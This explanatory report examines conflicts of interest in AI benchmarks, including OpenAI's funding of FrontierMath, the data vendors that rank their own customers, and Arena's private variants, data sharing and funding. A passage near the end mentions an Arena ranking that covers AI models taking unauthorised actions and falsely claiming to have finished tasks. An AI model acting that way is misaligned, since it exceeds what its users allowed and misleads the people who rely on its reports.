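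Epoch's freedom to publish was a safeguard, because OpenAI could not suppress a poor score. But the ban on sharing put competitors at a disadvantage. Google could learn that its model had solved less than 2% of the problems, but only OpenAI could read the problems and run the test on its unfinished models as often as it liked. Epoch AI notes that clients typically own the work they commission. Unlike most commissioned work, however, a benchmark is used by other people to compare the client with its competitors.

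Epoch introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems written by more than 60 mathematicians, in November 2024. It had already asked OpenAI for permission to disclose the company's support, but OpenAI gave it only in time for the announcement of o3 on 20 December. Epoch then added a footnote to its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch did not yet disclose that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions.

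Many of the mathematicians did not know that OpenAI was paying, partly because Epoch's contract barred it from naming OpenAI in public. Epoch could still have told every contributor that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but it did not do so consistently. Contributors who were not told had no chance to decline if they objected to helping an AI developer.

*‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* (Meyer, 2025) reported that one of Epoch's contractors complained about this on the forum LessWrong in January 2025. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and wrote that Epoch "should have pushed harder for the ability to be transparent". He also disclosed that OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the material. Besiroglu referred to a holdout set that would allow independent checks, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said Epoch was still developing it.

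Epoch published its clarification a few days later. It was finalising a holdout set of 50 problems, and OpenAI would receive the problem statements but not the solutions. Epoch also promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part.

### Why o3 scored 25% and later 10%

OpenAI announced in December that o3 had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath. No earlier model had solved more than about 2%. Epoch then tested the version OpenAI released to the public and got about 10% (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*), a result it published on 18 April the following year (TechRepublic, *OpenAI's o3*).

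There are innocent explanations for the difference. OpenAI said it had tuned the released model for speed, so Epoch was testing a different version. The December version probably also used more computing power, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said at the launch that the score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model used an unusually large amount of computing to answer. The problems may have differed too, since the version with 290 private problems described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* dates from February 2025, after the launch.

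A FrontierMath score can also depend on how attempts are counted. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a later model, GPT-5 Pro, solved six of 48 very hard problems in each of two runs, but not all the same ones. It scored 13% on each run, or 17% if a problem counts as solved when either run solved it.

By the standard of OpenAI's later playbook, the 25% score supported only a claim about best performance, and nobody outside OpenAI could use the system that achieved it. The o3 model that customers got in April solved fewer than half as many problems as the system in the December chart.

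Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained o3 on the FrontierMath problems. An OpenAI researcher denied it in a statement reproduced by bruce, an Effective Altruism Forum user. The researcher wrote that OpenAI downloaded the problems long after it had fixed the training data, and looked at o3's results only after choosing which version to announce. If so, OpenAI also didn't choose the version that did best on the problems, which would have given o3 an advantage even without training on them. Outsiders can't check this account because they can't inspect OpenAI's records.

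Glazer thought the score was genuine and that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about its internal tests. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, considered this naive. He argued that a scientist caught lying loses a career, but a company competing to dominate a market may gain from a lie that lasts just long enough to put it ahead. About four months passed before Epoch could publish a test of o3, which gives his argument some force, though it concerns motive and isn't evidence of what OpenAI did. Romer also predicted that OpenAI would not let Epoch assess o3 independently, but Epoch published an unflattering result within days of the model's release.

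### What the held-out problems show

Romer made a stronger objection to the planned holdout, which was that OpenAI would have the problem statements and so could pay mathematicians to solve them. He compared the company to a rich pupil who sees the exam questions in advance and gets help preparing the answers.

In July 2025 Epoch released Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, and it calls the original 300 problems Tiers 1–3. OpenAI funded both sets. In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI can read all 290 private problems and has solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, Epoch withholds 20 of the 48 private problems from OpenAI entirely, but OpenAI can read the other 28 and has their solutions.

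Epoch AI has reported how OpenAI's models did on each part. The table uses its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

| Model | Part of the benchmark | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved where it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

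A model that had trained on the solutions should do better on the problems OpenAI has, but on Tier 4 both models did worse on them. This is some evidence that OpenAI's access did not inflate these scores, though the withheld problems may be easier, and the results don't show whether it inflated o3's. On Tiers 1–3, scores were higher on the problems OpenAI has. Epoch found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant, but a moderate advantage could easily go undetected with such small holdouts.

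Errors in FrontierMath have been much easier to demonstrate than misuse of it. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. On 12 June it released a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
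| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

Epoch therefore changed or dropped 147 of 350 problems (42%). If every error in Tiers 1–3 had made the official answer wrong, someone who solved every problem in those tiers correctly would have scored about 57%. GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% would then have been close to the highest score possible. Both of o3's scores also came from the uncorrected problems.

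OpenAI still has exclusive access to a subset of the corrected benchmark. Epoch AI now discloses this on the benchmark's page, where it also refers to a conflict of interest statement and mentions no change in ownership.

### Data vendors that publish rankings

Unlike OpenAI, data vendors that publish benchmarks rank their customers' models and also sell those customers the material to improve those models.

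Scale AI, Mercor and Surge AI all supply data to AI developers and publish benchmarks or leaderboards. Scale publishes leaderboards through its Safety, Evaluation, and Alignment Lab (SEAL), which helped create Humanity's Last Exam. Mercor, which processes pay for some Project Lily contractors, publishes APEX, a benchmark of professional work in fields such as law and banking. Surge AI, whose spreadsheet of approved websites guided work on Anthropic's models, publishes its own leaderboards.

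In 2025 Scale AI announced an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, the government's AI testing body at the time, to develop new tests together. Developers could have Scale test their models and choose whether to share the results with the government. Scale described this as testing by "independent entities" and said developers could use the results to improve a model before release. Scale sells data for that purpose, so it could profit from the weaknesses its tests find. This is a conflict of interest even if every test is honest.

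A vendor might be tempted to flatter a large customer to keep its business. It might also prefer tests that every model fails, because a low score in law, for example, gives developers a reason to buy legal training data. The low first scores on Humanity's Last Exam would suit a company with that motive, but Scale built the test with a non-profit, and the organisers were open about how they filtered the questions.

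A data vendor's customer can also gain an unintended advantage. For example, a vendor might hire 50 lawyers to write training tasks and rubrics for developer A, then ask the same lawyers to write a benchmark of 200 legal tasks. Even if none of the tasks leaks, A's model has already trained on similar documents and learned what these lawyers reward. If that helps it pass eight more tasks, its score rises by four percentage points. Developer B, which buys its data elsewhere, might have the better model for most law firms and still rank lower.

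When Scale launched the SEAL leaderboards in 2024, it said it would keep the test items private and list a developer's model only the first time the developer encountered a set of prompts. These rules are sensible protection against memorisation, but they would not remove developer A's advantage, which comes from the people who wrote the tasks rather than the tasks themselves.

There is no public evidence that any of these vendors has raised a customer's score. The broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro, which Scale also built, are a reason to doubt the benchmark's scores but not a sign of favouritism. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because an outsider would need to know which developers had bought data on which subjects to check for favouritism, and these contracts are usually confidential.

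In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale for about $14 billion, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead AI work at Meta. Reuters reported that Google, then Scale's largest customer, planned to stop working with Scale. OpenAI also phased out its work with the company, though it said it had begun to do so before the deal. Scale said it remained independent.

These customers had a reason to leave even if they trusted Scale's leaderboards. A developer's guidelines and prompts reveal what it is trying to improve, and few companies would want a competitor to own half of the firm that holds them. Their departure also affects how far Scale's rankings can be trusted, because a vendor that depends on several rival developers risks losing the others if it favours one. After the deal, one of the companies Scale ranked was also a large shareholder, and Scale had fewer big customers with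 an interest in objecting to favouritism. Nobody has shown publicly that Meta's models benefited.

### What a simulation suggests about private test items

Epoch and Scale both rely on private test items to keep scores honest. Dave and colleagues used their simulated market to examine whether this brings scores closer to what users experience. Six invented developers compete over 40 monthly rounds, while 13 benchmarks gradually come into use. Each developer has some level of ability in reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work, meaning tasks a model carries out by itself. Leaving random noise aside, its score on a benchmark is

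score = Σ (c_k × w_k)

where c_k is the developer's ability in skill k and w_k is the weight the benchmark gives that skill. Users' satisfaction depends on the same abilities, but weighted by what the users need. The researchers then measured the gap between each benchmark's score and the satisfaction of the users whose needs it matched best.

They represented private items mainly by changing the weights somewhat. This change stands in for several things that can separate private scores from public ones, including memorised answers and training aimed at the test. When all 13 benchmarks went from public to private, the gap narrowed on ten and widened on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. Language models made the strategic decisions in these ten runs, and the same three gaps widened in every run. When simple rules replaced the language models, the gap narrowed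 on nine benchmarks.

In the clinical test, keeping items private can widen the gap between a model's score and its users' satisfaction. The test mainly measures knowledge, but the simulated developers had invested more in reasoning because the benchmarks as a whole rewarded it. Suppose a developer's model has an ability of 40 in knowledge and 70 in reasoning, and users' satisfaction with it is 48. If the public test weights knowledge at 65% and reasoning at 35%, the model scores 50.5, which is 2.5 points above satisfaction. If the private items weight both skills equally, the same model scores 55, and the gap grows to 7 points.

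Dave and colleagues also ran a version in which the private items had the same weights as the public ones. The consistent pattern disappeared, and each benchmark's gap widened in 40% to 70% of runs. The change in weights therefore explains the main result within the simulation.

It is much less clear how often this happens in practice. The "ten of 13" is not an estimate for real benchmarks, because the researchers chose the skills, most of the weights and the users' needs, and did not test whether any real holdout shifts credit in this way. When they counted only the users who care most about safety, four of the 13 benchmarks changed groups. Adding a test of specialist knowledge at the start stopped the clinical and legal gaps from widening in the rule-based runs.

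A simulation can, however, cast doubt on the common assumption that making a test private always makes its score more meaningful. It can also suggest that an evaluator check whether the private and public items require the same skills before attributing a difference in scores to cheating. On FrontierMath's Tier 4, for example, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the withheld problems, but this may mean only that the two groups of problems differ.

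### Who else would pay for a hard test

Epoch defended its agreement with OpenAI partly by saying that a benchmark of this quality "requires substantial resources". This is plausible, since Humanity's Last Exam offered $500,000 in prizes alone, before any spending on reviewers or staff. Developers are likely funders because they need hard tests for their own research, and they can also offer technical help, as OpenAI did. Without OpenAI's money, FrontierMath might have been smaller or not existed at all, in which case Epoch could not have used it to test the released o3.

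This is a good argument for accepting a developer's money, but a weaker one for the other terms. Paying mathematicians does not require secrecy about who pays them, and Besiroglu himself thought Epoch should have negotiated harder over this. Exclusive access is harder to judge. OpenAI may have paid largely to get a private measure of its own progress, in which case Epoch could not simply have refused it. The two sides have not published enough about the negotiations to settle this.

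Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommend that governments and philanthropists pay for continuous testing outside the leading developers, with held-out items under strict access controls. They note that leading benchmarks often stop distinguishing between models within two years, so a single grant would not be enough. They list their employer, the research organisation RAND, among those already doing some of this work, so RAND could benefit from the funding. Philanthropists can also have their own aims, but they are less likely than developers to have a model in the ranking.

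Epoch has since tried a different arrangement for a new benchmark of unsolved mathematical problems. A grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, supported the work described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. The pilot had 14 problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve, and programs called verifiers check whether a proposed solution works. Nobody knew the solutions when the benchmark came out, so there was no answer key to leak. Three mathematicians on an editorial board review problems that others propose, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*.

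Anyone can read the problems and try them on a model, but Epoch charges for access to the verifiers and uses the fees to expand the benchmark. It has committed to granting access uniformly and giving no buyer exclusive rights. A buyer whose model solves a problem must tell Epoch and the mathematician who contributed it, and all three share the right to publish the solution. AI developers are the most obvious customers, so Epoch still depends partly on companies whose models it tests.

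## Public voting leaderboards and private testing

Arena, which launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, also earns money from companies whose models it tests, but visitors to its website write the questions and judge the answers for free. A visitor might start a "battle", as Arena calls each comparison, by typing the question about sleep. The site sends the question to two models and shows both answers without the models' names, and the visitor votes for one or declares a tie.

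Arena then fits the Bradley-Terry model to the votes. A reward model scores each answer, whereas Arena gives each AI model one score based on all its battles:

score = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × s

Here s is the model's strength on the Bradley-Terry scale, and ln 10 is about 2.303. Leaving ties aside, a model that leads another by 100 points should win 64% of their battles, and one that leads by 20 points should win 53%. Arena can rank two models that have never been compared directly by using the formula to estimate the likely result from their battles against shared opponents.

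Nobody screens the voters or gives them guidelines, and the topics that interest them are not typical of the general public. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) cites a set of 33,000 Arena conversations with dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. It also cites research in which attackers could cheaply identify the anonymous models and vote for their favourite. Arena uses bot detection and limits votes from each internet address. A company can also improve its position without cheating, through the models it enters, how often voters see them and which scores Arena publishes.

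### Twenty-seven variants from Meta

Developers can test unreleased models on Arena under code names. To find out which companies did this, Singh and colleagues ran a script that collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the models who they were. They attributed 27 variants to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, as well as 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon, and found none from academic labs. They found another 16 Meta variants on a separate leaderboard for questions about images.

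Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer that competes with these companies and enters its own models on Arena. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that voters saw one of their models less often than proprietary ones. Their method can also misidentify models. Some of Arena's own experimental systems replied that they were ChatGPT, and the researchers had to reassign them by hand. However, Arena, then called LMArena, did not challenge the figure of 27 in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, though it challenged several of the paper's other figures.

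Testing many variants can raise a company's score even if they are all equally good. Suppose a company tests 27 variants with a true score of 1,200, and each measurement has a standard deviation of 10 points. By chance, some variants will score above 1,200 and others below. The highest of 27 random draws from a bell curve is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so

expected best score = 1,200 + 2.0 × 10 = 1,220

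A company can gain about 20 points without improving its models by testing many variants and publishing only the best score. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the expected gain is about 6 points from testing two variants, 15 from ten and 25 from a hundred. For evenly matched models, the standard deviation is about 347 / √n after n votes, so it falls to 10 points after roughly 1,200 votes. Singh and colleagues suggest a limit of three variants at a time, which would reduce the gain to about 8 points.

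Real variants differ in quality, which makes the gain larger. In Singh and colleagues' simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, though a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores, so the result was not evidence about Arena. LMArena's own estimate of the effect was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

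The paper and LMArena are closer than these numbers suggest. For 50 identical variants and 3,000 votes, the paper's appendix gives 17.7 points, using an approximation that is somewhat too high. A direct calculation gives about 14, not far from LMArena's 11. They mainly disagree about how to count variants that differ.

Suppose the true scores of the 27 variants also vary, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Combined with the 10-point measurement error, this gives the measured scores a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or 22.4, and the best is on average 45 points above the mean. About 36 of those points are real, because the company has found a variant that voters prefer, and the other 9 are luck. New votes gradually remove the luck, as LMArena argued. LMArena also reasonably argues that a benchmark should help developers find their best model. But if a competitor enters only one variant,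 the ranking compares one company's best attempt with another's typical one.

Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real leaderboard. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. LMArena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company can still benefit from noise if it can publish the higher score and discard the lower one.

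LMArena also denied having an "unstated policy". LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran Arena, had published rules in March 2024 for testing unreleased models anonymously. But in its reply, LMArena promised to state explicitly that companies could test several variants, which suggests the earlier rules had not made this clear.

It is less certain that Arena favoured large companies on purpose. LMArena said it accepted variants from anyone as far as capacity allowed, and had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January, more than for OpenAI or xAI. At least some of the Cohere models were part of the study. The researchers say they learned only after contacting Arena in November 2024 that companies were testing several variants. Large companies clearly used private testing more, but the evidence doesn't show whether Arena turned anyone away.

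Arena first responded that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison was disappointed because a company can still test dozens of variants, release the highest scorer and keep the other scores hidden. With those scores, users could see how much of a high rank came from repeated attempts.

### Who gets the battles and the data

Arena shows some models much more often than others. In Singh and colleagues' sample, a Google model and an OpenAI model each peaked at about 34% of a day's battles, while the highest daily figure for Reka, a small developer, was 3.3%. Google and OpenAI had many more models in the sample than Reka, so they had more chances of an unusually high figure. This probably exaggerates the gap, but it can hardly explain a tenfold difference.

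LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. Extra battles make a model's score more precise but don't raise it by themselves. They also give the developer more data, which may be the larger advantage. A developer that runs its model on its own servers receives every question LMArena sends to the model. Other developers could request only 20% of the data from their models' battles.

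The researchers estimated each company's share of this data from its share of battles. OpenAI had 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together had 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models had 8.9%. LMArena objected that a figure of 8.8% for open models left out Llama and other open-weight models, and said the correct share was 40.9%. The two open categories in the current paper total 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

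The gap in data is also smaller per model than per company. If the other 119 of the 243 models were proprietary, each had about 0.5% of the data on average, compared with 0.36% for an open-weight model and 0.22% for an open-source one. Large companies received so much partly because they entered so many models. Going from one private variant to three raised Cohere's share of the questions from 5.9% to 19.4%.

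Arena had also, without announcing it, almost stopped showing many older models. Of the 243 public models, 205 took part in ten battles or fewer on average between 3 March and 23 April 2025, but Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included 80% of the proprietary models and almost 90% of the open ones. LMArena did not contest these figures and promised to mark retired models. It has recorded them in a public list since June 2025, according to its *Chatbot Arena Policy*.

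Retiring models can distort the ranking because visitors' questions change over time. The share of questions in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025, so a model retired early has a score based mostly on questions in English. In a simulation with four invented models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the order of all four. The researchers had given the models very uneven abilities, so the result shows that such errors are possible but not how large they are on Arena.

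### Training on Arena's questions

To test how much Arena's data helps a model, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, each with a different share of Arena data. GPT-4o compared the copies' answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 questions from Arena. The researchers also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

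| Share of Arena data in fine-tuning | Battles won on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper's much-quoted gain of 112% is the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% on Arena-Hard. LMArena objected that Arena-Hard uses an AI judge and no human votes, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen on Arena itself. The objection is fair, but Arena's own researchers built Arena-Hard and reported that its rankings correlate closely with Arena's. That made it a reasonable choice for a team that could not collect thousands of human votes on each copy.

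The experiment is weaker evidence that the model learned only Arena's peculiarities. MMLU measures knowledge, which a short round of fine-tuning rarely changes much. Arena's conversations may be good practice for answering open questions. If so, the model would also improve on other open-ended tests. Comparing the three copies on questions from a different source would settle this.

Recent data also helps because visitors repeat questions. Of the questions that Arena sent to Cohere's models in December 2024, 7.3% were sent to them again word for word in January. A developer with a large sample of one month's questions therefore has some of the next month's questions in advance.

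### Llama 4 Maverick

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that this confused users, who found the model worse than some ranked below it. The version Meta had entered was slightly different from the one it released and was "optimized for conversationality". The data vendor Surge AI reports that when someone asked the Arena version what time it was, it replied with bullet points, bold text and emojis but no simple answer.

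Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the released version to the leaderboard. It said in a statement, which Willison quoted on 8 April, that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised to appeal to voters. Meta had partly disclosed this by putting "Experimental" in the model's name, but that was not enough for people who saw only a headline about its second place.

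This was a more serious problem than choosing the best of 27 variants, because a company that releases its best-scoring variant at least gives customers the model voters liked. Maverick's customers got a different model, and more votes on the experimental version would not have corrected the false impression of the released one. The episode also weakens LMArena's statement, in its reply to the paper a few weeks later, that it had always published results only for publicly available models. That may have been the rule, but LMArena had relied on Meta to follow it.

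### Correcting for style

Arena's researchers already knew that voters liked long, heavily formatted answers. In August 2024 they had introduced a correction called style control, which adds a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = (s_A − s_B) + g × d

P is the probability that model A beats model B, and s_A and s_B are their strengths. d measures how much longer or more heavily formatted A's answer is than B's, and g is how strongly that difference sways voters. The actual correction has separate terms for length, headings, bold text and lists. The computer estimates every g and the models' strengths from the same votes, then ranks the models by strength alone.

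If voters choose the longer of two otherwise equally good answers 55% of the time, a model that always writes the longer answer gains about 35 points in the uncorrected ranking. The correction removes this gain, which is larger than what a company would get by picking the luckiest of 27 identical variants.

Length had by far the largest effect on votes, and formatting had a smaller one. With the correction, small models such as GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 rose. Both rankings used the same votes, so the choice of formula determined which companies could advertise a high position.

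Style control can also overcorrect. Some answers are longer because they contain more useful information, and the formula can't distinguish useful length from padding. Features it doesn't measure, such as flattery or a confident tone, can still give an answer an advantage.

Surge AI checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the winning answer contained an invented detail about *The Wizard of Oz*. Choosing between two answers at random would produce about the same rate of disagreement with Surge, whereas InstructGPT's paid raters disagreed with one another only about 27% of the time. Surge sells the work of paid experts and runs its own leaderboards, so it has an interest in making volunteers look unreliable. Its examples still illustrate that few visitors check facts before voting.

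### From university project to company

Grants and donations paid for Chatbot Arena when it was a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, according to TechRider's *LMArena, startup cofondat de un român, devine „unicorn”*. It has since become a company with large investors.

| Funding round | Amount raised | Valuation | Lead investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | $600 million | Andreessen Horowitz and UC Investments |
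| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | Felicis and UC Investments |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures |

UC Investments manages the University of California's money. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) lists Salesforce Ventures and Dell Technologies Capital among the other investors in the latest round. Venture capital firms often own shares in several AI companies, so leaderboard readers would benefit from knowing which of Arena's investors also own part of a company it ranks.

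Arena began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses in September 2025. LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the labs it works with and reported annualized revenue of more than $30 million in December 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that this figure had reached $100 million by June 2026.

Like the data vendors that publish rankings, Arena has a conflict of interest because it sells services to companies it ranks. Strictly limiting private variants would make the ranking fairer, but large developers value them, and Arena now has a commercial reason to keep those developers happy. The volunteers whose votes make the service possible have no comparable influence over its rules.

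Singh and colleagues made five recommendations in 2025. The table compares them with the current rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | Arena's current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Arena shares unreleased models' results privately with the developer |
| Set a public limit on private variants | Developers may test several, as far as capacity allows |
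| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | Arena may retire models and sets no quotas |
| Show models in the way that reduces uncertainty fastest | Public models usually have equal chances, with some adjustments |
| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena therefore adopted the recommendation on listing retired models and changed how it chooses models for battles, but rejected the two recommendations that would most directly prevent selective publication. It also took other steps against lucky scores. If a company releases a model after testing it anonymously, Arena marks the score as preliminary until it has collected enough new votes. This rule covers more cases than the one Arena planned in its 2025 reply, which applied only to companies that tested more than ten models in parallel. However, the current rule no longer specifies 2,000 new votes, only "enough".

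If Arena pools the old and new votes, some of the luck remains. In the example with 27 identical variants, the winner gains 20 points by luck in its first 1,200 votes. Adding another 2,000 votes would reduce this gain to about 7.5 points. Calculating the final score from the new votes alone would remove it.

Other rules respond to the problem Maverick exposed. A developer that wants a score before general release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and Arena removes the model if it finds that they differ. Outsiders can help check this for an open-weight model, which they can download, but it is much harder to check for a model that runs only on the developer's servers. Arena's April 2026 rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, also let developers choose a system prompt for a public model. The current rules no longer mention this.

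Unreleased models could still appear in up to 80% of Arena's battles and produce up to 40% of all answers, because Arena guarantees only that every battle includes at least one public model and that at least 20% of battles are between two public models. Arena shares the resulting conversations with the unreleased models' developers to help them improve the models.

Arena publishes its ranking code, a log of changes to its method since July 2025 and a fraction of its data, and says anyone can use these to audit the leaderboard. An auditor can use them to check the calculation, but not necessarily to find out how many variants a company tried. In 2025 Singh and colleagues found that Arena had removed private battles from the data it released. The leaderboard rules also contain no provision for separating the paid service from the public ranking.

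With its October funding, Arena expanded beyond ranking models by which answers people prefer and launched a ranking of how well they stay aligned with human values, which covers unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. Cadena 3's *La plataforma de IA Arena alcanza una valoración de 3.1 mil millones* quotes Arena, in translation, describing its role as that of a "neutral third party". OpenAI's models lead the preliminary ranking, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth. Arena has named OpenAI as one of the labs it works with, but that isn't evidence that the order is wrong. Outsiders could judge the order better if Arena published at least a sample of the test cases and a list of the ranked companies that pay it.

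## How conflicts of interest are found

Arena has named a few of its customers, so readers of its ranking know that some of the ranked companies pay it. Readers usually learn about such a conflict of interest only if the organisation declares it or an insider reveals it. Researchers can also search published scores for signs of a conflict, although a suspicious pattern often has an innocent explanation.

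### What to declare

The simplest method is to ask evaluators to declare their interests. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that AI developers largely decide what outsiders test, who does the testing, who pays and how much the public learns. A useful declaration covers each of these arrangements, but even an honest one misses some conflicts.

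| What to declare | What readers learn | What they may still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Who paid for the test, and how much | Whether the evaluator hopes for more work |
| Ownership | Who owns the test items and the evaluator | Which other AI companies its investors own |
| Data access | Who has the items and solutions, and since when | Whether anyone trained a model on them |
| Publication rights | Whether the developer can delay, edit or block the results | Whether the evaluator softened its findings |
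| Payment terms | Whether the fee depends on the result | Whether a poor result would end the relationship |

Conflicts of interest that come from repeat business are hard to capture on a disclosure form. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that evaluators who depend on steady demand from AI companies have a reason to keep them happy. For example, an evaluator might declare a fixed fee of $50,000 while expecting four more contracts of the same size if the developer is satisfied. The declaration would be accurate, but it would omit the $200,000 the evaluator expects from those later contracts.

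An evaluator may also depend on a developer for things other than money. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers who rely on a company's models or computers may avoid findings that could jeopardize their future access, even if nobody censors them. The paper judges an evaluator's independence by whether the evaluator can choose what to test, publish freely, continue its work when the next model comes out, and attack a model's weaknesses without risking its access.

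Adan and colleagues applied these questions to 12 African evaluation projects and to three joint exercises by national AI safety institutes. For one exercise in 2025, Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Its staff were credited as co-authors, but there is no record of the institute running any of the models. Evaluators who designed a test without controlling the computers, funding or model access behind it never had more than partial independence. This follows partly from Adan and colleagues' definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat tests. Still, a declaration that listed only funding would not have shown who could repeat the work.

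### Full disclosure of a private test

A recent benchmark shows that an evaluator can disclose a lot without making its results checkable. Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026) ranked 11 AI systems in *IB²* on 128 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, charts, software tools and databases. All three work for Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses and competes with some of the companies whose systems they ranked.

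They disclose this conflict and say Iterate.ai paid for the study, including $245.99 to run the models. No AI company gave them discounts, free use or early access. They also disclose they did not consult the ranked companies or let them respond before publication.

The ranking leaves out Iterate.ai's own products, which removes the temptation to put them first. But the company originally built the tasks to check its own systems before release, so they may favour models that are good at whatever its customers need. The paper acknowledges that leaving out the products does not solve this problem, and that no design change could remove the conflict.

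Readers also can't check for such a bias themselves, because the tasks and answers are private. The paper concedes that a private test is "unfalsifiable by the reader". Wrong answers got into Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath despite expert review, so these 128 tasks may contain some too. The paper also reports that four of the seven groups of tasks no longer separate the best systems, but the researchers can't confirm this on unseen tasks because they used up their reserve in this round.

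The disclosures do let readers question the scoring. The benchmark counts a failed response, such as one in the wrong format, against the system. GPT-5.6 Luna would have come first if failed responses had been left out. A reader who can easily repair a badly formatted answer may prefer that ranking. Stenstrom and colleagues also suggest applying their procedure to someone else's public tasks, which would let outsiders check the results and remove the suspicion that Iterate.ai had fitted the tasks to its products.

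### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) uses 100 indicators to compare how much AI developers publish about their models. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14. The researchers changed many of the indicators for 2025, so part of the fall may come from the new criteria. But some companies also stopped publishing information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy used in training in 2024 but not in 2025, although it remained one of the most open companies.

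Three of the 100 indicators concern training data that people create for the developer: where it comes from, what instructions the workers receive and how the company treats them. A company could therefore publish nothing about its raters and still score 97. In 2023 all ten companies in the index were opaque about this work. In 2024 several said for the first time that they used no human labour to create training data. These statements do not reveal the guidelines of companies that employ thousands of raters.

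The index also covers whether outsiders assess a model's risks and whether others can reproduce the developer's tests, but it has no separate indicator for who pays the outside evaluators. A developer could score well on external evaluation while readers don't know that the evaluator depends on the developer's money. An indicator for evaluation funding would show when a developer hasn't disclosed this.

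*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores companies on what they disclose, so a high score is not evidence that a company has few conflicts of interest. A developer that discloses a serious conflict could score higher than one that has none but publishes little. Companies that prepared their own reports and worked closely with the researchers also scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures effort.

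### Complaints and leaks

Insiders can reveal arrangements that their employers don't declare. A contractor's complaint drew attention to OpenAI's role in FrontierMath, and leaked documents exposed the instructions that OpenAI's and xAI's raters received. Leaks can be specific, but a leaked guideline does not show whether it changed a model. The source may also have seen only part of the project or hold a grievance against the company.

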